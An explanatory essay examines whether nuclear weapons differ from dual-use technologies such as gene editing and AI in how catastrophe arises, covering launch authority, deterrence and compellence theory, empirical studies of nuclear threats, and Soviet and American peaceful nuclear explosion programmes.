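# Nuclear weapons, dual-use technologies and the human choice to misuse them

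## What is the distinction, and what argument rests on it?

Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering could each kill millions of people. A nuclear warhead is a finished weapon, which governments value for the destruction it can cause or threaten. Genetic engineering is a set of methods for changing the DNA of living things, and most people who use it want to understand life, treat disease or improve crops. Policy writers call it a dual-use technology because the same methods could help someone make a weapon. Some writers, at present mostly those discussing artificial intelligence (AI), argue from this difference that a capability with many good uses does not lead automatically to catastrophe, because somebody would have to decide to misuse it.

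The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles in hardened silos attached to bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *LGM-30G Minuteman III*, a fact sheet of April 2026. Each missile carries one warhead, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and has a range of more than 6,000 miles. Two officers are on alert around the clock in each underground launch centre, which cables connect to the silos. Each pair controls ten missiles and can fire them only on authenticated orders from the president, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III*. The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki had yields of 16 and 21 kilotons, a kiloton being the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT. Today's land-based warheads yield hundreds of kilotons, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can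 Start a Nuclear War?*. The Minuteman is used only as a weapon. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, which counts about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. For a Minuteman's warhead to kill anyone, a president has to order the launch and a crew has to carry it out, after which no further human action is needed.

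A gene-editing laboratory looks much like any other biology laboratory. Its best-known tool is CRISPR, in which a guide molecule steers an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. UCSF's *Editing the Code* describes a University of California trial that aims to correct the single-letter mutation behind sickle cell disease, a painful and life-shortening blood disorder. In 2025, a baby with an extremely rare and often fatal disease became the first person to receive a CRISPR therapy made for one patient (BioPharma Dive, 2026).

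Many researchers have gene-editing tools. Addgene, a nonprofit repository in the United States, ships plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry the editing machinery into cells. More than 1,400 laboratories have deposited CRISPR plasmids there, and researchers requested them 326,557 times between 2012 and 2025, according to Shepard, in *CRISPR Deposits, Distributions, and Other Stats*. A researcher in Laos who requested a set of plasmids in late 2025 received them in under two weeks, according to Jones, in *Strengthening Foundations*. None of this material is a weapon. Before a gene-editing laboratory could kill many people, someone would have to switch from patients' cells to a dangerous microbe, produce or alter it, and then release it or accidentally let it escape. Many gene-editing laboratories never handle such microbes.

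### The terms

A *single-purpose weapon* is a device designed to destroy, whose value lies in destroying or threatening to destroy. A warhead is the clearest example. A *dual-use technology* is a technology, material or body of knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or computing, is used across most of the economy. General-purpose technologies are almost always dual-use, but many dual-use items have a narrow range of uses. Certain specialty steels, for example, are useful to both ordinary manufacturers and bomb-makers. Genetic engineering has a wider range of uses than these steels but a narrower one than computing.

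Others define dual use differently. In arms control, the term usually means technology intended for civilian purposes that armed forces could also use (Lentzos, 2015, *Dual use in biology and biomedicine*). *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) identifies several competing definitions in official and scholarly use. The European Commission defines dual use by the item, which must have both civil and military uses. A 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report focuses on the user, contrasting legitimate work for human betterment with misuse for bioterrorism. A University of Maryland group also included well-intentioned research that inadvertently causes harm. The choice of definition matters for what follows because, under the Maryland definition, a dual-use technology can cause harm that nobody intended.

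The broad definition has a drawback too. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that every new technology or product has both beneficial and harmful uses. If he is right, "dual-use" distinguishes the warhead from nearly everything else people make, but the label alone doesn't show how dangerous a thing is. Robert Rosner's preface to Harris's volume mentions the chemistry of fireworks in imperial China, which by the tenth century had also produced "fire arrows" for battle. That chemistry was dual-use in the full sense, but the arrows threatened only people within their range.

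*Misuse* here means a deliberate choice by a person or group to use a capability to cause serious harm, whatever their motive and whether or not the act is legal. A lawful order to fire a nuclear missile at a city therefore counts as misuse, as does a terrorist's release of a virus. *Catastrophe* means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of civilization. A war with hundreds of nuclear warheads would reach that scale, though a single warhead on one city might not.

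### The argument

The technology writer Siegler, in *AI Am Become Death*, an essay on a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, comes close to the argument in its popular form. An atom bomb, on this view, has one purpose, or two if deterrence counts as a purpose. AI has good uses as well as bad ones, so the comparison between them "breaks down immediately". Siegler stops at the comparison and allows that the bad uses of AI could end up outweighing the good, though he thinks it unlikely. The fuller version adds a claim about how catastrophes come about:

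1. A nuclear weapon's value is only destructive or deterrent.
2. A general capability, such as genetic engineering or advanced AI, has large constructive value.
3. A general capability causes catastrophe only if a human chooses to misuse it.
4. So advanced capabilities do not automatically produce catastrophe.

Each premise has its own difficulties. Whether a weapon that nobody detonates can still have value, for instance, depends on how deterrence (threatening a cost to prevent an action) and compellence (threatening a cost to force a change of behaviour) work. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion rests almost entirely on the claim about human choice. The inference would be exactly as strong without the two claims about value. That gene editing can cure a child is an excellent reason to want it, and shows what a society would lose by giving it up, but doesn't tell us how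 often someone will try to make a plague.

The claim about choice is also weaker than it sounds. It means only that a catastrophe can't happen without misuse, and the argument contains nothing about how often misuse will occur. Whether that gap is serious depends on what "automatically" means in the conclusion, and people seem to use the word in at least three different ways.

### What "automatically" could mean

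One meaning is *inevitably*, meaning that given enough time, catastrophe comes whatever anyone does. A 2023 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists takes this view of nuclear weapons, arguing that a system which relies on them cannot be safe over the long run and that human failure will eventually bring a catastrophic nuclear war. Claims of this type rest on simple arithmetic. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent over a century and above 99.9 per cent over a thousand years. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but with any constant yearly chance above zero, the probability of catastrophe approaches certainty over time.

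The reasoning fails if the yearly chance shrinks fast enough. If it again starts at 1 per cent but halves every decade, the chance of catastrophe over the whole of the future is about 18 per cent. So anyone who believes catastrophe is inevitable must also believe that people will never make the danger fall quickly enough and keep it falling.

The argument works reasonably well against the claim that catastrophe is inevitable. If catastrophe requires a choice, and people can go on declining to make it, then catastrophe is avoidable. The second condition is an addition to the argument, and the Bulletin essay shows why it is needed. The essay attributes the coming war to human failure, but a war that depends on human choices can still be certain if people are sure to fail sooner or later. Even with the added condition, the conclusion is modest, because an avoidable catastrophe can still be likely.

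A more common worry is that catastrophe will happen *by default*, unless something prevents it. This claim is about what would happen if people took no special precautions, so it is compatible with a safe outcome if they do take them. People have taken many such precautions with nuclear weapons. Dumbacher lists permissive action links, which are systems fitted since the 1960s to block unauthorized use of American weapons, and a ban on training flights with live nuclear weapons, which followed accidents in Spain and Greenland.

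The argument fails here even if we grant every premise. An unlocked house is burgled only if someone chooses to burgle it, but householders lock their doors because they expect that someone will. Whether someone would release an engineered disease or misuse a powerful AI system depends on how many people could do it, how many would want to, and what stands in their way, and the premises don't cover any of these.

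"Automatically" can also mean *without anyone intending it*, as when a fault sets off an alarm. This sense fits the argument most closely, but it makes the conclusion a restatement of the premise that catastrophe comes only from deliberate misuse. Anyone who doubts that premise will doubt the conclusion for the same reason. The argument then depends on the factual question of whether accidents, errors or competitive pressure could produce a catastrophe that nobody chose. The Maryland group's definition of dual use allows for harm of that kind, so the premise is at least open to dispute.

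A person can intend an act without intending its result. A president who ordered a launch after a false alarm would intend the launch but believe it was retaliation, and nobody involved would have meant to start a nuclear war.

### A warhead needs a choice too

The same example exposes a flaw in the contrast that the argument starts from. *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, describes how an American nuclear launch would happen. Warning systems detect an apparent attack. The president joins an emergency call, on which the defense secretary and top military officers describe the threat and the options. An aide who is always close by carries a case, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of war plans. If the president decides to strike, he identifies himself with codes from a card he carries and sends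 the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which prepares the weapons for launch. He needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. He can also order a first strike when no attack is on the way.

Every stage of this involves a human decision, and governments have tried to keep it that way. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher worked on that commitment while in government.

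If "a nuclear weapon" replaces "a general capability", the third premise becomes "a nuclear weapon causes catastrophe only if a human chooses to use it", which is about as true as the original. By the same steps, it leads to the conclusion that nuclear weapons do not automatically produce catastrophe either. Some people would accept that conclusion. Herbert Lin, in a chapter of Harris's volume, observes that policymakers find nuclear weapons "highly unusable" and that nobody has used one in hostilities since 1945. But accepting it means giving up the contrast between nuclear weapons and general capabilities, because both require a human choice to cause catastrophe, and that shared requirement cannot by itself put them in different classes.

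A defender could answer that the two choices differ in kind, because the missile crew uses the device as its designers intended, whereas the rogue biologist diverts a method from its proper ends. That difference is real and may matter a good deal when people assign blame, but it concerns purpose, not whether a person makes the decision. The choices also differ in how much work remains afterward. The president's order takes effect within minutes, on a weapon that already exists, while the biologist still has to make one and could fail or attract attention at many points.

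Conversely, one could object that the nuclear choice is hardly free. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate a president who wanted to retaliate before incoming warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Critics of prompt launch add that the United States received false warnings of attack several times during the Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Weiner (2023) quotes, saw that some nuclear threats work because the final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control". His book *The Strategy of Conflict* calls this the threat that leaves something to chance. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) argues that nuclear states' current efforts to prevent deliberate attack, which include keeping missiles ready to fire and holding regular launch exercises, have raised the risk of use by blunder,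 accident or mistake.

If these critics are right, the third premise is weaker for warheads than it first appeared. Accidents are possible in laboratories too, so anyone who wants to keep the two classes apart would need another way to distinguish them.

### What else could separate them

The most obvious distinction between nuclear weapons and dual-use technologies is that the latter have more alternative uses. A government that dismantled its last warhead would give up a means of destruction and deterrence, while one that closed its last gene-editing laboratory would give up cures. A ban on gene editing would therefore sacrifice far more than a ban on nuclear weapons. The distinction is strongest, though, when one compares a finished weapon with a whole field of knowledge. Siegler concedes that nuclear technology also produces electricity, but sets the point aside because the people he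 is answering have bombs in mind. The difference in alternative uses is much smaller between nuclear physics and genetics, or between a warhead and a cultured plague.

The number of holders also differs. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, while Addgene says it has shipped materials to researchers in 113 countries. The comparison is rough, because very few people who order plasmids could make a pathogen. Still, the dual-use technology is clearly more widespread, which is a problem for the argument. A capability with constructive uses spreads because people want it for good reasons, and the more people hold it, the more might misuse it. By this measure, the dual-use technology could be the more worrying of the two, even though each holder is far less dangerous than a president with a missile force.

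Ease of control tends to follow from the other two. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology, although dual-use, has a clear line between civilian and military uses. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel for plutonium, so inspectors know which activities to look for. Reactors, centrifuges and fuel are also hard to move across a border unseen. They find no such line in AI. Lentzos describes a similar problem in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, permits research for peaceful and defensive purposes, but in basic research the permitted and forbidden work may use the same techniques. Harris adds that deterrence and reprisal have played a large part in preventing nuclear use, but are much less effective against a biological attack because the victim may be unable to tell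 who carried it out.

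## How can a nuclear weapon have value without being detonated?

A warhead in its silo can affect what other governments do, because they know what it could do to them. The American strategist Bernard Brodie made this point in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he edited within months of Hiroshima. Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but now had to be to avert them. An atomic war would damage both sides so badly that victory would be worth little, but a country that could guarantee to strike back might never have to fight one.

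Schelling developed the idea in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which separates brute force from the power to hurt. An army can use force to seize a province whether or not the people there cooperate, but the power to hurt is only useful for bargaining. A threat to bomb a city achieves nothing unless the other side decides to give way, and it works best if it is never carried out. Schelling also coined the word "compellence" and distinguished it from deterrence. A government that wants to deter can announce its threat and wait, while one that wants to compel usually has to begin some action, set a deadline, and convince its opponent that complying will end the pressure.

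### What a deterrent needs

A deterrent must first be able to do harm that the opponent would find unacceptable, and nuclear weapons have this capability to an extraordinary degree. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction and World Politics*, notes for a 2018 course at MIT, Van Evera writes that the atomic bomb was about a thousand times as powerful as TNT, and the hydrogen bomb another thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb. Warheads are also cheap, light and easy to hide relative to the damage they do, so protecting them is much easier than destroying them.

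The threat must also be clear enough for the opponent to know which action will bring the punishment. In October 1969, President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert to get the Soviet Union to push North Vietnam towards a peace settlement. For more than two weeks, the United States kept extra bombers on alert and flew nuclear-armed B-52s in circles over the polar ice cap. But according to Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, nothing clearly tied the alert to the demand, and Soviet leaders had to guess its purpose. Nixon was trying to compel the Soviet Union to act, but a threat meant to deter can fail in the same way.

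Making the threat credible is harder, because a country that has just lost its cities gains nothing by destroying someone else's. The problem is worse in extended deterrence, where the threat is meant to protect an ally, because few people expect a government to sacrifice its own cities for another country's. Schelling's best-known example of a remedy is the Western garrison in West Berlin. It was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers, and the United States would then have found it very hard to stay out of the war.

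Finally, enough of the force has to survive an attack to strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy say an attacker could remove this capability by destroying every weapon in one blow, cutting the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever remained. Governments protect their weapons by hiding, hardening or moving them. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could still lose its cities. From the 1960s to the 1980s, however, the US Navy was fairly successful at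 tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean.

The size of an arsenal also matters, up to a point. A strike that destroys 90 per cent of ten warheads leaves one, while a strike that destroys 99 per cent of a thousand leaves ten. Van Evera infers that the competition between India and Pakistan is more dangerous than the US-Soviet one was, because even a rather inefficient first strike might disarm a country with a small arsenal. Once each side can destroy the other's society after absorbing an attack, extra warheads change very little.

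### How likely does retaliation have to be?

Brodie argued in 1946 that a good chance of retaliation, or even a belief that there is a good chance, is enough to deter an attack.

Suppose a government is considering an attack. If nobody retaliates, it gains G. If the victim does retaliate, the attacker ends up losing C. Call the chance of retaliation p, and count holding back as zero. On average, attacking is then worth

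(1 − p)G − pC

The government does better to hold back when this is less than zero, which happens when

p > G / (G + C)

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 990, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. At any higher chance of retaliation, the attacker should expect to lose more than it gains. If the loss were only 10, as it might be in a limited conventional counterattack, the threshold would be 50 per cent. This difference explains much of the appeal of nuclear deterrence. A leader could be 95 per cent sure that a nuclear-armed opponent would back down and still have good reason not to attack, because the remaining 5 per cent chance of retaliation is above the 1 per cent threshold.

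The model leaves out a great deal, however, including any loss from holding back, because it gives the status quo a value of zero. A government may expect such a loss if, for example, it thinks an enemy is about to strike first or that it will soon fall from power. If it expects to lose L by holding back, the threshold rises to (G + L)/(G + C). With the same G and C as before, and L at 490, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter an attack, so an arsenal that deters easily in quiet times could fail in a crisis.

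The model also treats p and C as fixed, but an attacker can reduce both by striking first at the victim's weapons. The decision also depends on what the attacker believes p to be, rather than its true value. Van Evera lists several conditions that nuclear-armed actors must meet for deterrence to bring peace, and most of them fit this model. The actors must hold territory and be unable to attack anonymously or pass weapons on in secret, or p will be close to zero. They must care about casualties, or C will be small. They must not value conquest too highly, or G will be large, and they must see their situation fairly accurately. Terrorists may not meet several of these conditions, which is one reason Van Evera thinks biological weapons would be harder to deter. The calculation also assumes a considered decision, so it does not cover a launch by accident or after a false alarm.

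### Leaving something to chance

A low threshold does not fully solve the problem of credibility. If retaliating would be suicidal, a rational opponent might put the chance of it at zero. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980, first published in 1960) proposes a solution called the threat that leaves something to chance. A government can take steps that make nuclear war somewhat more likely and let the risk grow until the other side gives in, without threatening to start a war deliberately.

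History News Network illustrates the idea with two people tied together at the edge of a cliff. One will win a large prize as soon as the other gives in. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can dance closer and closer to the edge. To win, the dancer only needs to show more willingness than the other to risk an accidental fall.

The threshold formula also applies here. Each side should accept a risk of disaster of up to G/(G + C), where G is now the value of getting its way. Suppose C, the loss from a nuclear war, is 990 for each side, and one side values the disputed object at 10 and the other at 30. The first should tolerate a risk of up to 1 per cent, and the second a risk of up to about 3 per cent. If the second side raises the risk to 2 per cent, the first should concede. Winter-Levy calls this a balance of nerves rather than a balance of power. The American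 economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage on the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

This also suggests why compelling an opponent should be harder than deterring one. The target of a compellent threat already has what the other side demands, and people tend to fight harder to keep something than to get it. Van Evera thinks defenders nearly always win contests of will for this reason.

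This method works only if the danger is real. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States put its forces on their second-highest level of alert. The alert showed how much American leaders cared, but such alerts also multiply the opportunities for a mistake. Even leaders who use these threats skilfully will eventually be unlucky if they use them often enough.

### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

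When deterrence succeeds, nothing happens, and it is hard to prove why. The result of a compellent threat is easier to observe, because the target either meets the demand or doesn't. Even so, scholars neglected compellence for decades. *Militarized Compellent Threats*, a paper by the political scientist Todd Sechser, reports a search of security articles that found 152 with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

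Two studies that used different data reached opposite conclusions in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization*. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) examined a new dataset of 210 demands that states backed with threats of military force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the pair's later book. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 16 per cent of the time when their target had no nuclear weapons.

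Sechser and Fuhrmann offer two explanations. First, nuclear weapons are bad tools for seizing things. If Pakistan attacked Indian forces in Kashmir with nuclear weapons, it would kill people it claims as its own and might make part of the land uninhabitable. Pakistan could threaten New Delhi instead, but carrying out that threat would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps military intervention. Second, the stakes are usually too low to justify such consequences, because a state that makes a compellent demand wants something it has so far managed to live without.

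Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, asked whether the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win a crisis. Kroenig argues that a larger arsenal reduces the damage its owner expects to suffer in a nuclear war, perhaps because it could destroy some enemy weapons before their launch. In the terms used above, superiority lowers C. If it cut a state's expected loss from 990 to 490, the risk that state could tolerate over a prize worth 10 would double from 1 to 2 per cent. Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from the older International Crisis Behavior dataset, divided into 52 observations. States with nuclear superiority achieved their basic goals 53 per cent of the time, and inferior states 15 per cent.

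In the argument that followed, mostly on the blog Duck of Minerva, Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that the superior side had won only ten of the 20 crises, which they compared to a coin flip. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, correctly replied that many crises have no winner, so the proper comparison is with how often the inferior side wins. Counted by crisis, at least one superior state achieved its goals in 11 cases (55 per cent) and at least one inferior state in four (20 per cent). With only 20 crises, though, recoding a few of them would change these results considerably.

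Several of these cases could be coded differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, object that Kroenig entered each event twice, so that the Cuban missile crisis appears both as an American victory and as a Soviet defeat. Kroenig answers that this is standard practice, since both sides can win or both can lose. That justifies two entries, but they are not independent evidence. A more serious objection is that Kroenig compared the Soviet arsenal separately with those of Britain and France, which made the Soviet Union the superior side in parts of the 1961 Berlin crisis, although the United States had promised to defend both countries. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that the effect of superiority disappears once they take alliances into account. Kroenig replies that allies don't always act together. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States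 itself pressed Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. Kroenig also reports that the result holds when the analysis leaves out states with a nuclear-armed protector.

The two sides also disagreed about which cases belong in the data. In the Congo in 1964, the United States helped fly in Belgian paratroopers, who rescued hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. Kroenig codes this as an American victory, although the United States made no demand and the Soviet Union made no concession. He thinks the line between deterring and compelling is too blurred to justify excluding such cases. For example, Kennedy's demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba was compellence if the status quo was the situation after the missiles arrived, and deterrence if it was the situation before.

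Kroenig (2013) also criticizes the rival dataset because, in some statistical models that use it, threats by militarily weaker states succeed more often, which seems absurd. But this may be because weak states make threats only when they expect to win, while strong states can demand more. If one state demands a whole province and another demands an apology, equal success rates wouldn't show that they had equal power.

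Later work has mostly weakened the case for superiority. *Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins et al.) reanalyses Kroenig's data and finds that the result does not hold under other reasonable coding and modelling choices. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses declassified documents and transcripts from four crises that advocates of superiority often cite, including Cuba and the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. It concludes that the leaders making nuclear decisions did not experience superiority as leverage. *Threading the Needle* (2025) also gives superiority a limited role. It argues that a nuclear power can sometimes coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory, but that good opportunities to do so are likely to be rare.

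Only six of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data involved a nuclear threat, according to Downes and Glaser. The share in Kroenig's data is also small, at 17 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann deliberately included the other threats to test a common belief that nuclear weapons give their owners leverage even when nobody mentions them. Their figures are good evidence against that belief, but we can learn much less from them about what happens when a government does threaten to use the bomb.

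Downes and Glaser searched for every case since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and backed the demand with an open or implied nuclear threat. They found ten and judged that three succeeded.

| Year | Threat by | Target | Demand | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal region | No; they left, very likely for other reasons |
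| 1958 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union | China | Resume border talks | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union | China | Resume border talks | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
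| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | No; Egypt complied, very likely for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | No, apart from brief minimal compliance |

The success against Japan is a poor example of value without detonation, because President Truman's warning came after the bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. That leaves two successes in nine attempts. One was the Cuban crisis, in which Downes and Glaser think both sides got part of what they wanted. The other came in August 1969, when Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on China's nuclear facilities. In June, Soviet bombers had practised attacks on mock-ups of those facilities, without success.

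In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the published version of their study, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that both camps have overlooked how states get into crises. A government that expects a nuclear threat and isn't prepared to face it will usually back down early. The states that stay in a crisis tend to be about equally determined, so the number of warheads doesn't predict the winner, and the outcome depends on what each side reveals about its interests during the crisis. The nuclear balance should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. Their theory fits the cases reasonably well, but ten threats are too few to test it properly.

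Kyle Beardsley raises a further difficulty with all of these comparisons in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book. States do not acquire nuclear weapons at random. Ambitious states and states with dangerous neighbours are more likely to build them, and their threats might have been unusually successful or unsuccessful even without them. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that nuclear crises differ in kind, so it is unsurprising that the findings change with the choice of cases and methods. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that owning the bomb lets a government get its way in ordinary disputes, but it leaves open how much an explicit nuclear threat can achieve when the stakes are very high.

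### Why has nobody used one since 1945?

If nuclear weapons are poor tools for compelling others to act, most of their value without detonation must come from deterrence. The main evidence is that there has been no nuclear attack since Nagasaki and no full-scale war between the great powers, but deterrence is only one explanation for this.

*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on nuclear non-use, describes two main schools of thought. One attributes restraint to fear of retaliation, and the other to a moral constraint often called the nuclear taboo, which Nina Tannenwald did most to document. According to the taboo explanation, leaders came to see nuclear weapons as so unacceptable that using them was almost unthinkable, even where it might have helped. A third explanation is luck. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said decades later that luck had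 prevented a nuclear war.

The most useful cases for separating fear from morality are wars against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Downes and Glaser found no British nuclear threat. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, and neither used a nuclear weapon. Fear of nuclear retaliation by the enemy can't explain this, but the taboo isn't the only other possible explanation. Britain could win without nuclear weapons, North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed ally, and scattered guerrillas make poor targets. Leaders might also have respected the taboo out of self-interest, because breaking it could set a precedent that others would later use against them.

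Russia's war in Ukraine raises the same difficulty. In the autumn of 2022, when Russia faced a devastating loss around Kherson, nuclear risk became more prominent than at any time since the Cuban crisis, according to *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026). Researchers at a German institute compiled 257 pages of Russian nuclear statements and the responses to them up to June 2023. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. It may have feared a Western response, feared angering China and India, or seen little military advantage in it, and all of these could be true together.

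Luck is harder still to assess, because a long run without disaster is compatible with very different levels of danger. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without it. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 92 per cent, so making the yearly risk ten times smaller only about doubles the likelihood of the record we have. The record does count against very high estimates, since at 5 per cent a year the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would have been less than 2 per cent.

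*Nuclear Shibboleths* describes how researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of cases with survey experiments, wargames and virtual-reality simulations. These can show whether people respond more to the risk of retaliation or to moral considerations. But participants know that no city will be destroyed, and very few have ever had the authority to launch a missile.

The explanations also weaken one another. If everyone knew that the taboo would stop any leader from ordering a launch, nuclear threats would be empty and deterrence would fail. If deterrence depends on taking real risks, as Schelling thought, a government that practises it also depends on luck.

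### Is deterrent value separate from destructive value?

A nuclear warhead can deter attacks for its entire working life without killing anyone, and if its owner ever has to retaliate with it, deterrence has already failed. Deterrence is therefore a very different use from destruction, but it depends on the capacity to destroy. If all of a country's warheads turned out to be duds, it would lose its deterrent as soon as its enemies found out.

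*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) revisits Fuhrmann's argument from a year earlier that some countries can gain benefits of deterrence without building a bomb. Here too, other governments would have reason to hold back only because destruction is possible later.

Deterrence depends on what an attacker believes, so in principle a government could deter an attack by keeping its weapons and secretly resolving never to use them. The Soviet Union seems to have been bluffing when it threatened Britain and France with rockets in 1956. A bluff is harder to sustain for decades, because thousands of people train to carry out the orders and each new leader would have to keep the secret while appearing willing to use the weapons. In practice, most of the system for retaliation has to be real.

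In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the moral problem that deterrence poses for a government. He imagines a case in which someone can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. The retaliation would kill many innocent people and do no good, but nobody has to carry it out if the intention prevents the attack. Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do.

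This conflicts with a principle many people find obvious, that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. Kavka answers that the principle holds in ordinary cases, where people intend to do something because they want to do it. Someone who intends to retaliate only in order to deter an attack doesn't want to retaliate. A critic can reply that the intention is still risky, because if deterrence fails, there will be people in place who are ready to commit a massacre. Whether Kavka is right in a particular case therefore depends partly on how likely deterrence is to work, and the record since 1945 gives only a rough idea of that.

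Another paradox is that a good person may be unable to form the intention to retaliate in the first place. You can't sincerely intend to launch if you know that you would never do so once the attack had happened. Kavka concludes that a rational and morally good person might have reason to become less good, in order to be able to form the intention that prevents the attack.

The argument's first premise is that a nuclear weapon's value is only destructive or deterrent. These are two ways for an owner to use the same destructive capacity. The deterrent value can still be real. If nuclear weapons prevented even one war between the great powers, they may have saved more lives than most medicines. But they can deter war only while someone is ready to kill on an enormous scale, whereas a doctor can use gene editing to treat a patient without threatening anybody.

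One technical solution to Kavka's problem is to build a machine that retaliates automatically. Once it was built, nobody would need to form a wicked intention or carry it out, and an attacker would have no reason to expect leaders to hold back. But a faulty sensor could set off a strike that destroys a country. As far as outsiders know, governments have kept people in the chain of command, even though this makes the threat a little less believable.

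## Is there a sharp line between a weapon and a dual-use technology?

The claim that a nuclear weapon is good only for destruction and deterrence is nearly true by definition, since few people would call a device a weapon if it had been built for something else. A more interesting claim is that nuclear explosives have no other use. The United States and the Soviet Union tested this between 1961 and 1988 by setting off 134 nuclear explosions in civilian programmes, hoping among other things to dig canals and release natural gas.

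### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Project Plowshare, the American programme for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, began in 1957. Hydrogen bombs had made such uses more plausible, because their main fuel was fairly cheap and left almost no long-lived radioactive products, according to *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998). Nordyke used to direct a research centre at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and is fairly sympathetic to both the American and Soviet programmes.

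Plowshare carried out 12 field experiments. Six tested ways of making craters, mostly in preparation for a new sea-level canal across Central America. Power Magazine is much harsher than Nordyke about the attempts at earthmoving, and describes the results as only "a couple of obscure holes in the ground". The other six experiments took place deep underground. The United States invited observers from every UN country to the first of these, Gnome, in 1961, and a cloud of radioactive gas escaped shortly after the explosion. Three later explosions broke up rock to release natural gas, and produced significantly more than conventional wells nearby. The gas contained a little tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Engineers reduced the projected public exposure to less than 1 per cent of natural background radiation, but the public wouldn't accept any added radioactivity, and the method needed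 hundreds of wells to pay for itself. The programme ended in 1977.

The Soviet programme was about ten times larger, with 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988.

| Purpose | Explosions | Result, according to Nordyke |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the Earth's crust and upper mantle with seismic waves | 39 | Widely used; produced an enormous volume of data |
| Underground storage, mostly for gas condensate | 25 | Widely used, but almost half the cavities at two salt sites failed |
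| Raising oil and gas output | 21 | Output rose, but industry never adopted the method on a large scale |
| Making heavy elements | 13 | Unlikely to match the output of reactors |
| Reservoirs, canals and dams | 10 | Abandoned |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four wells closed |
| Other | 9 | Mixed |

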